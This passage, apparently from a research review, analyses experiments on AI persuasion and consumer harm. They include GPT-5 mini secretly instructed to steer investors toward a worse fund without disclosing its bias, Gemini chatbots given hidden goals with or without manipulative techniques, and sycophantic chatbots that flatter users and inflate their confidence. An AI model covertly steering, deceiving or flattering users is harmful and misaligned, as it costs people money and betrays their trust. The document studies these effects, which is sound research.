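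By this measure, X makes people slightly better at telling fair contracts from unfair ones, yet they sign 20 more of every 100 unfair contracts. This happens because X also makes them much more willing to sign. The threshold, c, falls from −0.26 with no help to −0.90 with X, and a lower c means that people sign more readily.

Even X's improvement in d′ depends on the formula's assumptions. With or without X, the gap between the acceptance rates for fair and unfair contracts is 20 percentage points, and people make the right decision 60% of the time. d′ rises only because, on a bell curve, moving from 70% to 90% takes a bigger shift than moving from 50% to 70%. If people's impressions of fair and unfair contracts don't follow two bell curves of equal width, the gain may not be real. Researchers should therefore report both acceptance rates alongside d′.

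The formula also fails when a participant accepts every fair contract or no unfair ones, because z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones, used a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. With this correction, someone who accepts all 10 fair contracts scores 10.5/11, or about 95%.

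If an assistant merely made people suspicious, cutting acceptance of unfair contracts from 50% to 30% and of fair ones from 70% to 50%, d′ would stay at 0.52 because people would be no better at telling the two apart. Something similar seems to have happened with Bad News, an online game meant to protect players from misinformation. *Re-examining the bad news game* describes a reanalysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, who found in all but two cases that the game made players more reluctant to judge news true without making them better at telling true news from false. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* adds that players may only have changed how they used the rating scale. That is less of a concern when participants decide whether to sign a contract with money at stake.

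Whether X does harm overall depends on what each mistake costs and how common unfair contracts are. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) makes the same point about the best threshold for any yes-or-no decision. Suppose that signing a fair contract gains a person $100 and signing an unfair one loses $200. The totals for 200 contracts would be:

| | 100 fair, 100 unfair | 180 fair, 20 unfair |
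|---|---|---|
| No help | −$3,000 | +$10,600 |
| Assistant X | −$5,000 | +$13,400 |
| Assistant Y | +$3,500 | +$14,300 |

With these stakes, X is better than no help whenever more than two-thirds of contracts are fair. A study with equal numbers of fair and unfair contracts could therefore make an assistant look harmful when it helps people in ordinary life. Research on news has the same weakness. *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* acknowledges that its participants saw as many false items as true ones, although most of the news people see outside an experiment is true. For contracts, researchers could report the result for several plausible shares of fair contracts, since the real share is hard to estimate.

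### How many participants

Suppose 50% of people accept an unfair contract without help, and researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 60%. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the number of people that each group needs:

n = (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The acceptance rates p₁ and p₂ are 0.5 and 0.6. The significance level α is 5%, meaning a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none, which makes the first z-value 1.96. Power (1 − β) is the chance of detecting a real effect of this size, and 80% power makes the second z-value 0.84. So n = 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 385 people per group. A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer* gives 388.

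The number of participants needed depends on the size of the effect. Detecting a rise to 70%, as with X, would take only 91 people per group, while detecting a rise to 55% would take 1,562. Researchers have to guess the effect size in advance, and Gan warns that even a modest overestimate can leave a study too small.

If 10% of participants drop out, the study must recruit 428 people per group to finish with 385, or 2,140 across five groups. Comparing four kinds of help with no help also makes at least one false positive more likely. Dividing the 5% risk of a false positive equally among the four comparisons corrects for this, but raises the requirement to about 547 per group before dropouts.

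Showing each person several contracts reduces the number of participants needed, but one person's answers tend to be similar. If each participant judges 10 unfair contracts and the correlation between their answers is 0.2, the study needs about 108 people per group, rather than the 39 it would need if the answers were uncorrelated. The contracts should also vary, because an effect found on ten phone plans may not hold for leases.

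Changes in discrimination are harder to detect than changes in acceptance. Showing that X raises d′ from 0.52 to 0.76 would take roughly 1,150 independent judgements of fair contracts and as many of unfair ones in each group. A study with 91 people per group could easily detect that X makes people sign more unfair contracts but miss the improvement in d′.

### What these designs miss

Simulated users (language models that play the customer) cost much less than human participants. But they can't show whether a real person would sign, and they may change what the assistant says. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative tactics in conversations with simulated participants than with real ones, probably because the two groups behave differently.

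A survey that asks people whether the assistant influenced them would miss much of the effect. In the 2024 shopping experiment, 39% of participants did not notice the attempt to steer them, and Salvi and colleagues report that the vast majority of their participants detected no steering.

A single session leaves out most of what happens when people consider a real contract. They may wait a day, ask a friend or go back to the chatbot with a new question. They may also come to trust the assistant more over months of good advice, or less after a bad surprise. A single-session study could overstate the harm for people who would have reconsidered, and understate it for those who have come to rely on the assistant.

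Paid online participants differ from the public too. Conlon and Schwardmann recruited theirs to match American adults on age, gender and race, yet 58.7% had a college degree, compared with 33.6% of the adult population. Education might help people notice a bad clause, so the sample might understate the harm. Results may also differ between countries. When Akbulut and colleagues compared India with the UK and the US, 22 of 24 tests showed a significant difference in how people's beliefs or behaviour changed.

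### Exposing people to bad terms

Researchers can't push volunteers into contracts that harm them. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they used invented funds and small bonuses, and no investment took place. Afterwards, participants watched a video and read an explanation of what had happened, then had to take a quiz to show they understood it. An ethics committee chaired by independent academics oversaw the work.

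A contract study would need similar protections. No agreement should bind anyone after the session, and researchers could top up everyone's payment to what the better contract would have paid. Announcing the top-up beforehand would remove the stakes, so participants would have to consent without knowing about it. The debrief matters more than usual because someone who has just heard a persuasive case for ignoring exit fees might apply it to their own phone plan.

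These limits also restrict what experiments can contribute to law. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, and an ethical experiment can't cause harm on that scale. Researchers can show that an assistant costs people 76 cents in a laboratory, but they have to argue separately that it would cost them $76 on a real contract. A company could run a safer experiment with real contracts by giving a random half of its customers a balanced assistant and leaving the rest with the usual checkout page. If the assistant worked as intended, nobody would be worse off than today, but the experiment would measure only how many bad agreements balanced advice prevents.

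## Experiments in which a chatbot promotes the worse option

No published experiment appears to have tested contract terms. The closest evidence comes from investment studies in which researchers secretly instructed a chatbot to promote one fund over another. The experiment by Greubel and colleagues is the most useful of these because one of its two funds was worse than the other in at least one respect and better in none.

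### Two fees and one better fund

Investors in the experiment received 100 units of play money in each of six periods, and 400 units were worth £1. They first decided how much of each 100 to put into a fund that tracked an invented share index, with a minimum of 15. The rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. In each period, the index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%. Investors then saw the exact fees of two providers and chose one of them:

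- Fund A charged 2 units for each purchase and 9% of the final value.
- Fund B charged 6 units for each purchase and 3% of the final value.

Each fund is cheaper on one fee, but once an investor has fixed the amount, x, one fund always pays more. Fund A pays out 0.91 × (x − 2) × g and Fund B pays out 0.97 × (x − 6) × g, where g depends on how the index moves, is always positive and is the same for both. Fund A's advantage is therefore (4 − 0.06x) × g, so Fund A is better up to x = 66 and Fund B is better from x = 67.

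With x = 45, Fund A pays 39.13 × g and Fund B pays 37.83 × g. With x = 100, Fund A pays 89.18 × g and Fund B pays 91.18 × g. The payouts in units for the best and worst possible markets are:

| Invested per period | Index rises six times | Index falls six times | Better fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | A 649, B 627 | A 165, B 160 | A |
| 100 | A 1,479, B 1,512 | A 376, B 385 | B |

The better fund is also the one with the lower total when the purchase fee, as a percentage of x, is added to the final fee. An honest assistant could have explained this simple rule in two sentences. For x = 45, the totals are about 13.4% for Fund A and 16.3% for Fund B. For x = 100, they are 11% for Fund A and 9% for Fund B.

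The worse fund pays 3.3% less than the better one at x = 45 and 2.2% less at x = 100. On real savings of £50,000, a 2.2% loss would be £1,100. In the experiment, choosing the worse fund cost only about 4 pence on average at x = 45 and 6 pence at x = 100, and no value of x would have raised the average cost above about 9 pence. Because so little was at stake, the chatbot's effect on choices could be larger in the experiment than it would be for a real savings plan or a lease.

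### The chatbot's instructions

The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and had access to the investor's chosen amount and the fees. A random draw decided which fund it would promote. Its instructions were to help the investor understand the two funds in simple, friendly language and no more than three short sentences. If the investor asked for a recommendation or seemed undecided, it had to "subtly steer" them towards the chosen fund. It could never mention that it favoured a fund, and it could do only simple calculations, and only if the investor explicitly asked.

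When Greubel and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to find the better fund for 1,000 random amounts, without telling it to promote either fund, it was right 99% of the time. Its bad advice therefore came from the instructions, not from errors in arithmetic.

The experiment ran online in April and May 2026. Of the 3,700 people in the final sample, 2,300 were investors who chose a fund. The others acted as advisers or as a bank that stood to gain from the investor's choice. Investors had to send their adviser at least one message and could send up to ten.

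Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The table shows the share who did so after receiving advice.

| Adviser | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's, with the bank's interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Other participants, paid if they succeeded | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Participants who said they worked as financial advisers, paid if they succeeded | 82.2% | 38.4% |

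When the neutral chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of correct choices fell by 29.3 percentage points. Assuming nobody moved against the advice, the chatbot led about 46% of the people who would have chosen correctly to make a mistake. With one line of its instructions changed so that it promoted the better fund, the same chatbot prevented about 65% of the mistakes people would otherwise have made.

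These figures can be used to estimate how often a steered assistant has to be right before people are better off using it. If the chatbot promotes the better fund in a share q of cases, investors choose correctly 87.2q + 34.4(1 − q) percent of the time. This is higher than 63.7% when q is above about 55%, assuming that every mistake costs the same. A phone company's assistant that always promotes the company's own plan could exceed this threshold if that plan is usually the best available, but it would still harm the customers for whom the plan is wrong.

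The comparison with no advice is slightly weaker than it looks because Greubel and colleagues ran the different kinds of advice on different days instead of randomly assigning people to advice or no advice. The groups differed somewhat in age, occupation and region. Adjusting for such differences changed the estimates only a little, to a gain of 21.6 points from good advice and a loss of 30.2 points from bad advice. A random draw did decide which fund each chatbot promoted, so the 52.8-point gap between good advice (87.2%) and bad advice (34.4%) is strong evidence that the instructions mattered.

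### Who followed the bad advice

The 63.7% figure overstates how well unaided investors compared fees. Most chose Fund B whether or not it was better. Greubel and colleagues suggest that people may have chosen the lower percentage fee, which resembles the headline cost of a real fund. That choice was correct only for those who had invested 67 units or more.

To separate discrimination from a general preference for one fund, we can apply the d′ formula to the share of investors who chose Fund A.

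| | Chose A when A was better | Chose A when A was worse | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 28.1% | 12.3% | 0.58 |
| Neutral chatbot promoting A | 74.4% | 51.6% | 0.62 |
| Neutral chatbot promoting B | 15.8% | 5.0% | 0.64 |

The chatbot greatly changed how many people chose Fund A but barely changed how well they told a good choice from a bad one. Investors mostly became more willing to choose whichever fund the chatbot favoured, and didn't learn to compare the fees. A steered assistant that explains a lease might likewise make tenants more willing to sign without changing how well they spot a bad one.

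This calculation is limited because investors chose their own amounts, so those for whom Fund A was better weren't the same kind of people as those for whom Fund B was better. The bank's chatbot also gave a less consistent result, with a d′ of 1.01 when it promoted Fund A and 0.62 when it promoted Fund B. The groups are small enough that this difference could be due to chance.

Financial literacy gave people only modest protection. Investors who put in 67 units or more scored higher on financial literacy, and 87.7% of them chose correctly without advice, but only 48.4% did when the neutral chatbot promoted the worse fund. Among all investors who got bad advice from either chatbot, each extra correct answer on a four-question financial literacy test was associated with a chance of choosing correctly that was about 5 percentage points higher. Even a perfect score would add only about 20 points,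 which is too little to offset a fall of nearly 30 points in correct choices.

Investors also did not seem to notice that the advice was bad. They rated their satisfaction with the neutral chatbot's advice at 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. A company relying on customer ratings would have seen a slight dip in satisfaction while most of its customers made a mistake.

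### Whether the chatbot told the truth

Greubel and colleagues don't report whether the chatbot's arguments for the worse fund were true. The instructions didn't require the chatbot to be truthful.

An assistant could promote either fund truthfully. Fund A is the worse choice for an investor putting in 100 units, but it does take only 2 units from each purchase, while Fund B takes 6. An assistant that said this and left out the final fees would be using selective truth. If it said that Fund A would cost less overall, it would be lying. The chatbot's instructions never let it recommend the other fund, so when an investor asked directly which fund would pay out more, it had to dodge the question or give a false answer.

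The researchers' analysis of the chats doesn't show whether the AI advisers' arguments were accurate. They used GPT-5 mini to sort the arguments into types and found that AI advisers used the fees as an argument in 90.8% of conversations, but those arguments could have been accurate, misleading or false. They also had the model score how persuasive each conversation was, and told it to ignore whether the arguments were correct.

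The experiment is therefore strong evidence about steered assistants, but weaker evidence about assistants that mislead using only true statements. The effect of true statements alone might be smaller than 29.3 points, or about as large, since the misleading but true statement in the land negotiation did almost as much damage as the lie. Checking the existing conversations against the fee table would help show which is right.

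### A warning that gave few details

In the bank version, another participant played the investor's bank and received £2.50 if the investor chose the fund that the chatbot promoted. The researchers told investors that the bank's bonus depended on their choice and expected this to make them more sceptical, but it had no clear effect. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% of investors chose correctly, compared with 34.4% with the neutral chatbot.

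The experiment can't rule out a small benefit from the disclosure. The difference of 0.8 points has a standard error of 4.0, so the data are compatible with the disclosure helping almost 9 in every 100 investors or harming about 7. But even helping 9 in every 100 would raise correct choices only to about 43%, far below the 63.7% among people who had no adviser.

The disclosure also didn't tell investors how large the bonus was or which fund would trigger it. Someone told only that the bank might gain from their choice has a reason to be careful, but can't tell which fund to be wary of. A notice that said "the bank earns £2.50 if you choose Fund A" might have worked better. An equivalent notice for a phone contract would name the plan that earns the company the most, instead of saying that the assistant belongs to the company.

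The investors' passive attitude is striking because a random draw decided which fund the chatbot promoted, so it was about as likely to promote the worse fund as the better one. An investor who understood this would have asked the chatbot about the fees and ignored its recommendation. But nobody had told the investors about the draw, and in everyday life a recommendation is usually at least somewhat informative.

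### People as persuaders

Human advisers also persuaded investors to choose the worse fund, but less often. When ordinary participants promoted it, 48.8% of investors chose the better fund, 13.6 percentage points more than with the bank's chatbot. Both groups of investors knew that someone else might profit from their choice, so the comparison is fair in that respect. The human advisers earned £2.50 if they succeeded.

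Ordinary people may be poor at selling funds, so the researchers added 200 investors whose advisers said they worked in the profession. These advisers were more persuasive than the ordinary participants. When they promoted the worse fund, 38.4% of investors chose the better one, compared with 34.8% for the two chatbot versions combined, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), a press release about the experiment, reports that AI was more persuasive than "human financial advisers" throughout the study. This is accurate for the ordinary participants who played that role, but the evidence on professionals is much less clear.

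Longer conversations don't explain the chatbot's advantage over human advisers, since investors most often sent just one message to either. The AI's replies tended to be longer, and it used arguments about fees in more conversations (90.8% against 80.5%), but neither difference accounted for much of the gap in success. The success rate was about 35 percentage points higher when the adviser gave a clear recommendation, but human advisers did this about as often as the AI.

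Greubel and colleagues' best predictor was the persuasiveness score, which averaged 6.22 out of 9 for AI advice and 4.73 for human advice. Controlling for the score reduced the gap in success between AI and people from 12.2 points to 2.2. This is hard to interpret, since explaining the AI's greater success by its more persuasive advice is nearly circular. GPT-5 mini was also scoring conversations it had partly written, although Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results. Investors might have trusted an AI label more than a human one, and the experiment didn't test the same words under different labels.

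Akbulut and colleagues cite two other studies in which AI models could persuade people more effectively than paid human persuaders or political consultants. For a company, though, the lower cost may be the bigger attraction. Even a chatbot that is only as persuasive as a trained salesperson can talk to every customer at the checkout and follow the same instructions each time.

### A hidden goal and a ban on deception

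The Google DeepMind experiments come closer to testing selective truth. They comprised nine studies with 10,101 participants in total, one study for each combination of three subjects (finance, health and public policy) and three countries. All nine studies used Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers gave both versions of the chatbot a hidden goal. They told one version to use specific manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, and the other to pursue its goal without inventing misinformation or deceiving the participant.

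In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a stable fund and a risky fund with higher potential returns. They then either talked to the chatbot for at least five rounds or turned over cards with arguments that favoured one fund. Afterwards, they divided the money again. Finally, they could keep a small bonus, such as $1, or stake it on their chosen strategy.

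The percentages below come from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues report. The first row covers people who initially put most of their money in the fund that was not promoted, and the second covers people who started out neutral or already favoured the promoted fund.

| Outcome | One-sided cards | Chatbot told not to deceive | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved most of their money to the promoted fund | 35.2% | 62.3% | 65.1% |
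| Moved at least half of their remaining money to the promoted fund | 16.8% | 41.7% | 49.1% |
| Staked the bonus | 52.1% | 59.9% | 62.3% |
| Asked to speak to a professional adviser | 17.0% | 19.2% | 19.7% |

The chatbot told not to deceive anyone was far more persuasive than the cards, although the cards were also one-sided. Telling the chatbot to manipulate people added little. Among people who initially favoured the other fund, the difference between 62.3% and 65.1% could easily be due to chance, as could the difference in staking the bonus. Only the second row shows a clear extra effect of manipulation, about 7 points.

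A company could therefore persuade nearly as many customers by telling its assistant to promote a plan without lying as by giving it a list of psychological tricks. The first instruction would also look much better to a regulator who asked to see it.

We don't know how well the model followed the ban in the finance studies. The researchers counted manipulative techniques only in the public policy conversations, where they appeared in 8.8% of the model's replies under the ban and 30.3% when its instructions called for manipulation. Those figures cover techniques such as making people feel guilty, and a reply can contain none of them and still be false. The funds were fictional and came with short descriptions, so if the model added any detail about a fund's holdings or record, it may well have made it up.

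Neither fund was worse than the other in every respect, so moving to the promoted one wasn't necessarily a mistake. A young saver might sensibly take more risk after a good conversation about long-term returns. The finance studies show that a chatbot can change what people choose, but not how often it left them worse off.

The health results are a reason not to generalise too quickly. Participants chose between two invented food supplements, one more effective and the other with fewer side effects. Among those who initially preferred the supplement that the chatbot was not promoting, 46.3% switched after seeing the cards, 40.7% after talking to the chatbot told not to deceive, and 55.1% after talking to the manipulative one. Here, the instruction to manipulate made a large difference, and the ban on deception seems to have removed any advantage over the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest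 that the model's built-in caution about health may have made it less persuasive. Models may be similarly cautious about legal questions, so a steered assistant could be less persuasive about a lease than about a fund.

Participants in the finance studies tended to agree that the main priority of the chatbot with the hidden goal was helping them make the best decision for themselves. Their average rating for this statement was 3.80 on a five-point scale, and 3.82 for the manipulative version. Asking customers whether an assistant is on their side would not have revealed which instructions it had, or even that it had a hidden goal.

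### Persuading people with facts

Presenting facts may be one way chatbots persuade people without obvious tricks. Akbulut and colleagues summarise a large study of political persuasion by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), which found that the amount of factual detail in messages mattered more than the size of the model or tailoring messages to the individual. They also describe experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which chatbots won over voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

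Because people respond to evidence, as we generally want them to, an assistant with many true facts on one side can be very persuasive. For example, an assistant promoting Contract F could list its monthly price, data allowance, coverage, free calls abroad and discount on a new handset but never mention the $400 exit fee, and the customer might reasonably feel well informed.

The evidence on how facts affect persuasion comes from politics, where people often have firm opinions and rarely gain or lose money by changing them. The fund experiment is a poor test of the same idea because its chatbot could write only three short sentences at a time and the funds differed only in their two fees. Advisers who used the fees as an argument were not clearly more or less successful, but the researchers recorded only whether an adviser did so, not how many facts the adviser gave. A contract assistant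 with no length limit would have many more facts to use.

### Hypothetical choices and higher spending

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-Driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment with 233 participants. Each talked to one of three AI agents about decisions such as a purchase or how to resolve a conflict with another person, and rated the options before and after the conversation. Comparing the two sets of ratings is a sensible way to separate the agent's influence from participants' existing preferences. Greubel and colleagues cite this work and the DeepMind studies as evidence that models with a set goal can influence people's judgements and decisions.

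The choices in this experiment were hypothetical, so a higher rating for a bad option doesn't show that anyone would have paid for it. The sample was also small. If the three groups were about equal, each had around 78 people. By the sample-size formula for comparing two acceptance rates, that is enough to reliably detect a rise from 50% to about 72%, but not a smaller one. The personal scenarios are still a useful addition because people often consider contracts under emotional pressure. For example, a tenant who has to move out next week may be much easier to steer than someone comparing index funds.

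Amit Zac and Michal Gal studied shopping advice in *The Price of Advice* (2025). Greubel and colleagues cite it, together with the 2024 shopping experiment, as evidence that conversational AI can change what consumers prefer and how much they spend. Higher spending alone is a poor measure of harm, since a shopper might pay $20 more for shoes that last twice as long, or $20 less for shoes that don't fit.

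### From choosing a fund to signing a contract

The fund experiment resembles a contract decision in some important ways. Contracts often combine a low headline price with a charge elsewhere, and people have to put the two together to see what they will pay. Sellers also recommend products that are strictly worse than the alternatives. Greubel and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Santosh Anagol and colleagues in which life insurance agents in India, working for commission, recommended such policies. Insurance policies are contracts, so these human agents were steering customers towards unfavourable agreements.

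But investors in the fund experiment couldn't refuse both funds, whereas a customer can often walk away from a contract. An assistant might find it easier to change which phone plan someone picks than to persuade them to sign up for one at all. The closest these studies come to a yes-or-no decision is the DeepMind experiment, in which people could keep their bonus or stake it. The share who staked it was about 8 percentage points higher with the chatbot instructed not to deceive than with the cards, compared with a 27-point difference for switching funds. The smaller figure may be a better estimate of how much a chatbot affects whether people accept a contract they could easily refuse.

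Investors could see both funds' fees for themselves, and many still followed bad advice. Contracts are probably also more dangerous because a customer who hasn't read the contract depends on the assistant for the facts as well as the recommendation. A steered assistant can leave out a clause that the customer would have noticed in a list of only two items.

An assistant could also change a customer's beliefs about her own future. There was no reason to test this in the fund experiment, because the investor had already fixed the amount, which made the better fund certain. With Contracts F and G, the better choice depends on how likely the customer is to leave early. If an assistant truthfully points out that most people who plan to move abroad end up postponing it, she might lower her estimate from 40% to 20%. F would then look $22 cheaper on average, but if her original estimate was right,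 choosing F would cost her $76 more.

This also limits one of the remedies that Greubel and colleagues propose, which is that a firm should not recommend a product if an equivalent one pays at least as much in every case and more in some, unless the firm documents a reason specific to the client. This rule would have stopped the chatbot from promoting the worse fund, but it would not stop an assistant from recommending F to a customer with a 40% chance of leaving, because F is not a dominated option.

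## Experiments on agreeable assistants

The chatbots in the fund experiments promoted a product because researchers had told them to. Nobody has told ChatGPT to get a lease signed when a tenant asks about one, but it may still agree with her if she says she loves the flat. This could make someone who is keen to sign even more likely to do so. In the broadest experiment on sycophancy, ordinary chatbots had the opposite effect, although a more flattering version lost most or all of that benefit.

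### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,510 American adults ten tasks each, chosen at random from 30. The tasks included dividing money between savings and a share fund, estimating a tax bill, deciding how much to give a stranger, and a hypothetical choice between leasing a hybrid car and a conventional one. Real money was at stake in 24 of the 30. Conlon and Schwardmann took the tasks from a set that other economists had already used and left out just one, so they couldn't pick only decisions that suited a particular result.

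Participants read about each decision, answered two comprehension questions and said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to no chat, a chat with an ordinary chatbot, or a chat with a more sycophantic one. Both chatbots ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The sycophantic chatbot's instructions differed from the ordinary one's by one sentence: "Help them feel confident in the way they're leaning and the reasons they provide." Each chat opened with a pre-written message stating the participant's leaning, which the participant could edit, and lasted about three minutes.

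Even the ordinary chatbot favoured the user's side. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument for an option if the user leaned towards that option than if they leaned away from it. On average, 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's side. For the more sycophantic version, the figures were 59 points and 77%.

Without a chat, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. If a chatbot pushes people further the way they already lean, this gap should grow.

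| Comparison | Change in the gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot against no chat | 0.22 smaller |
| More sycophantic chatbot against no chat | 0.03 smaller |
| More sycophantic chatbot against ordinary chatbot | 0.18 larger |

The ordinary chatbot brought people's choices closer together, even though it mostly argued for what they already wanted. The change of 0.03 could easily be due to chance, as the data are compatible with a gap between 0.10 smaller and 0.04 larger. The extra sycophancy affected people, but not enough to leave their choices further apart than if they had decided alone.

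The extra sentence weakened the effect more with the newer model. With GPT-4o, the sycophantic version still narrowed the gap by 0.12, compared with 0.17 for the ordinary version. With GPT-5.2, the ordinary version narrowed the gap by 0.26, while the sycophantic version widened it slightly, which could be due to chance. This may be because newer models are better at following an instruction to flatter.

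The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, but the change was statistically significant in only ten, even by a lenient standard. Only one task, a hypothetical purchase of two bags of coffee, showed any sign of a wider gap. Chance alone would produce about one such borderline result in 30 tasks. But buying coffee is more like signing up for a phone plan than most of the other tasks are, so the coffee task would be worth repeating with a real purchase.

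### Drawing choices together is not always protection

The ordinary chatbot moved both groups by about 0.11 standard deviations, so it would make keen people less likely to sign a contract and wary people more likely to. Whether this protects people from unfavourable agreements depends on how many are keen to begin with.

Suppose 100 people consider a bad contract that looks attractive, and 80 are keen and 20 are wary. Without advice, 85% of the keen and 40% of the wary sign, a total of 76 people. For a yes-or-no choice like this, 0.11 standard deviations is about 5 percentage points, so with the ordinary chatbot 80% of the keen and 45% of the wary would sign, a total of 73. If the contract looked as bad as it was, and only 20 people were keen and 80 were wary, the same shifts would raise the total from 49 to 52.

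These numbers are invented, apart from the size of the shift, but they suggest that an ordinary chatbot helps most with bad contracts that look good, which are probably the ones that most need a second opinion. The benefit is small, and the same shift would lead a few keen people to reject good contracts.

### Why information might outweigh flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot flattered people but also told them things they had overlooked. For example, a customer who is keen on Contract F already knows that it saves her $5 a month. Another argument for F adds little, but one mention of the $400 exit fee might change her mind. She may also discount the praise because she expects it, or find criticism easier to accept when it comes with some praise.

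Several results support this account. In the seven tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did, so the content of the advice seems to have mattered more than the compliments. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap less, which suggests that people weren't reacting against obvious flattery. Extra thinking time doesn't explain the result either, since tasks with longer deliberation showed no larger effect.

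Chatting may instead have made people choose more randomly, which would also draw the two groups together. Random choices wouldn't have improved accuracy, but Conlon and Schwardmann found some evidence that randomness contributed to the narrowing in the three yes-or-no tasks. When they replaced those choices with how sure participants felt, the overall narrowing fell from about 0.21 to 0.13. Signing an agreement is a yes-or-no choice, so the smaller figure may be the better guide to those decisions.

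Before publishing, they asked 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to predict the result. Most (84.7%) correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic, and 82.3% expected it to push people further in the direction they were already leaning. Only six predicted both that a sycophantic chatbot would make people's choices more similar and that sycophancy itself would weaken this effect. The predictions show that experts did not all expect sycophancy to be harmless in these tasks. Their surprise doesn't make the finding more likely to be true, since experts can be wrong in either direction.

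The result probably applies to other ordinary chatbots. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, and every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments. About 65% were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and sycophancy has shown no clear trend since 2024. People who used AI at least weekly benefited more than people who used it less often.

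The effect on confidence is more worrying. The more sycophantic chatbot barely changed the gap in choices, but it widened the gap in people's confidence in their initial leaning by 0.12 standard deviations. In tasks without a correct answer, it also made people more certain of their final choice than the ordinary chatbot did. Someone who feels more certain about a lease might stop comparing flats, which an experiment that ends with a single choice can't measure.

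### Personal conflicts and the choice of comparison group

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models said that the writer was not at fault in 51% of these cases.

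They then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict of this kind and read a chatbot's reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot over eight rounds. Afterwards, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who had talked to the other one. They were also 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The differences were larger in the imagined conflicts, at 2.04 and 1.45 points.

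Neither experiment had a group that talked to no AI, so the results don't show how much of the difference between the chatbots was harm from the sycophantic one. In the live chats, people's average rating of being in the right was about 5.2 with the sycophantic chatbot and 4.2 with the other. If people who talked to no AI would also have averaged 5.2, the sycophantic chatbot did no harm and the other one made people more self-critical. If they would have averaged 4.2, harm from the sycophantic chatbot accounts for the whole difference. Their average could also fall between these values or outside them.

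In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used the more sycophantic of two chatbots made choices 0.18 standard deviations further apart than people who used the other, but no further apart than people who decided alone. Without the no-chat group, the paper might have looked like another warning about sycophancy.

A tenant deciding whether to ask a chatbot about her lease needs to know how people fare with no advice, while a company deciding how agreeable to make its assistant needs a comparison with a less agreeable assistant. Cheng and colleagues' results give the company a good reason to reduce sycophancy, regardless of what would have happened without any AI.

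Results also depend on how the less agreeable chatbot behaves. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that neither agreed nor disagreed. A second pass of the model removed affirming language from the neutral chatbot's replies. In one experiment, 1,099 people used one of the two chatbots to think through conflicts. After a single conversation, people who used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who used the neutral one. This suggests that part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found may have come from their non-sycophantic chatbot challenging people, although the result is not a failed replication because the two studies measured different things.

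Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may be more harmful when a decision touches someone's identity or ego. People probably care less about having guessed a tax bill correctly than about being in the right in a quarrel with a friend. An agreement for a first flat or a franchise might touch someone's identity or ego, though most phone contracts don't.

### Whether users prefer to hear that they are right

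If people prefer sycophantic assistants, companies have a reason to build them. In both of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants slightly preferred the less sycophantic chatbot. They rated the more sycophantic one 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again.

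These results are compatible if people like the amount of agreement that ordinary chatbots already provide but don't want more. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested this more directly with four versions of GPT-5.4 mini. The ordinary version had no special instructions, one was told to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. When simulated users kept pushing a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version still ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one.

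When 200 people discussed policy with the assistant, they nevertheless rated the accurate version lowest. On five-point scales, it scored 0.78 points lower than the ordinary version for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so no participant knowingly preferred a wrong answer to a right one.

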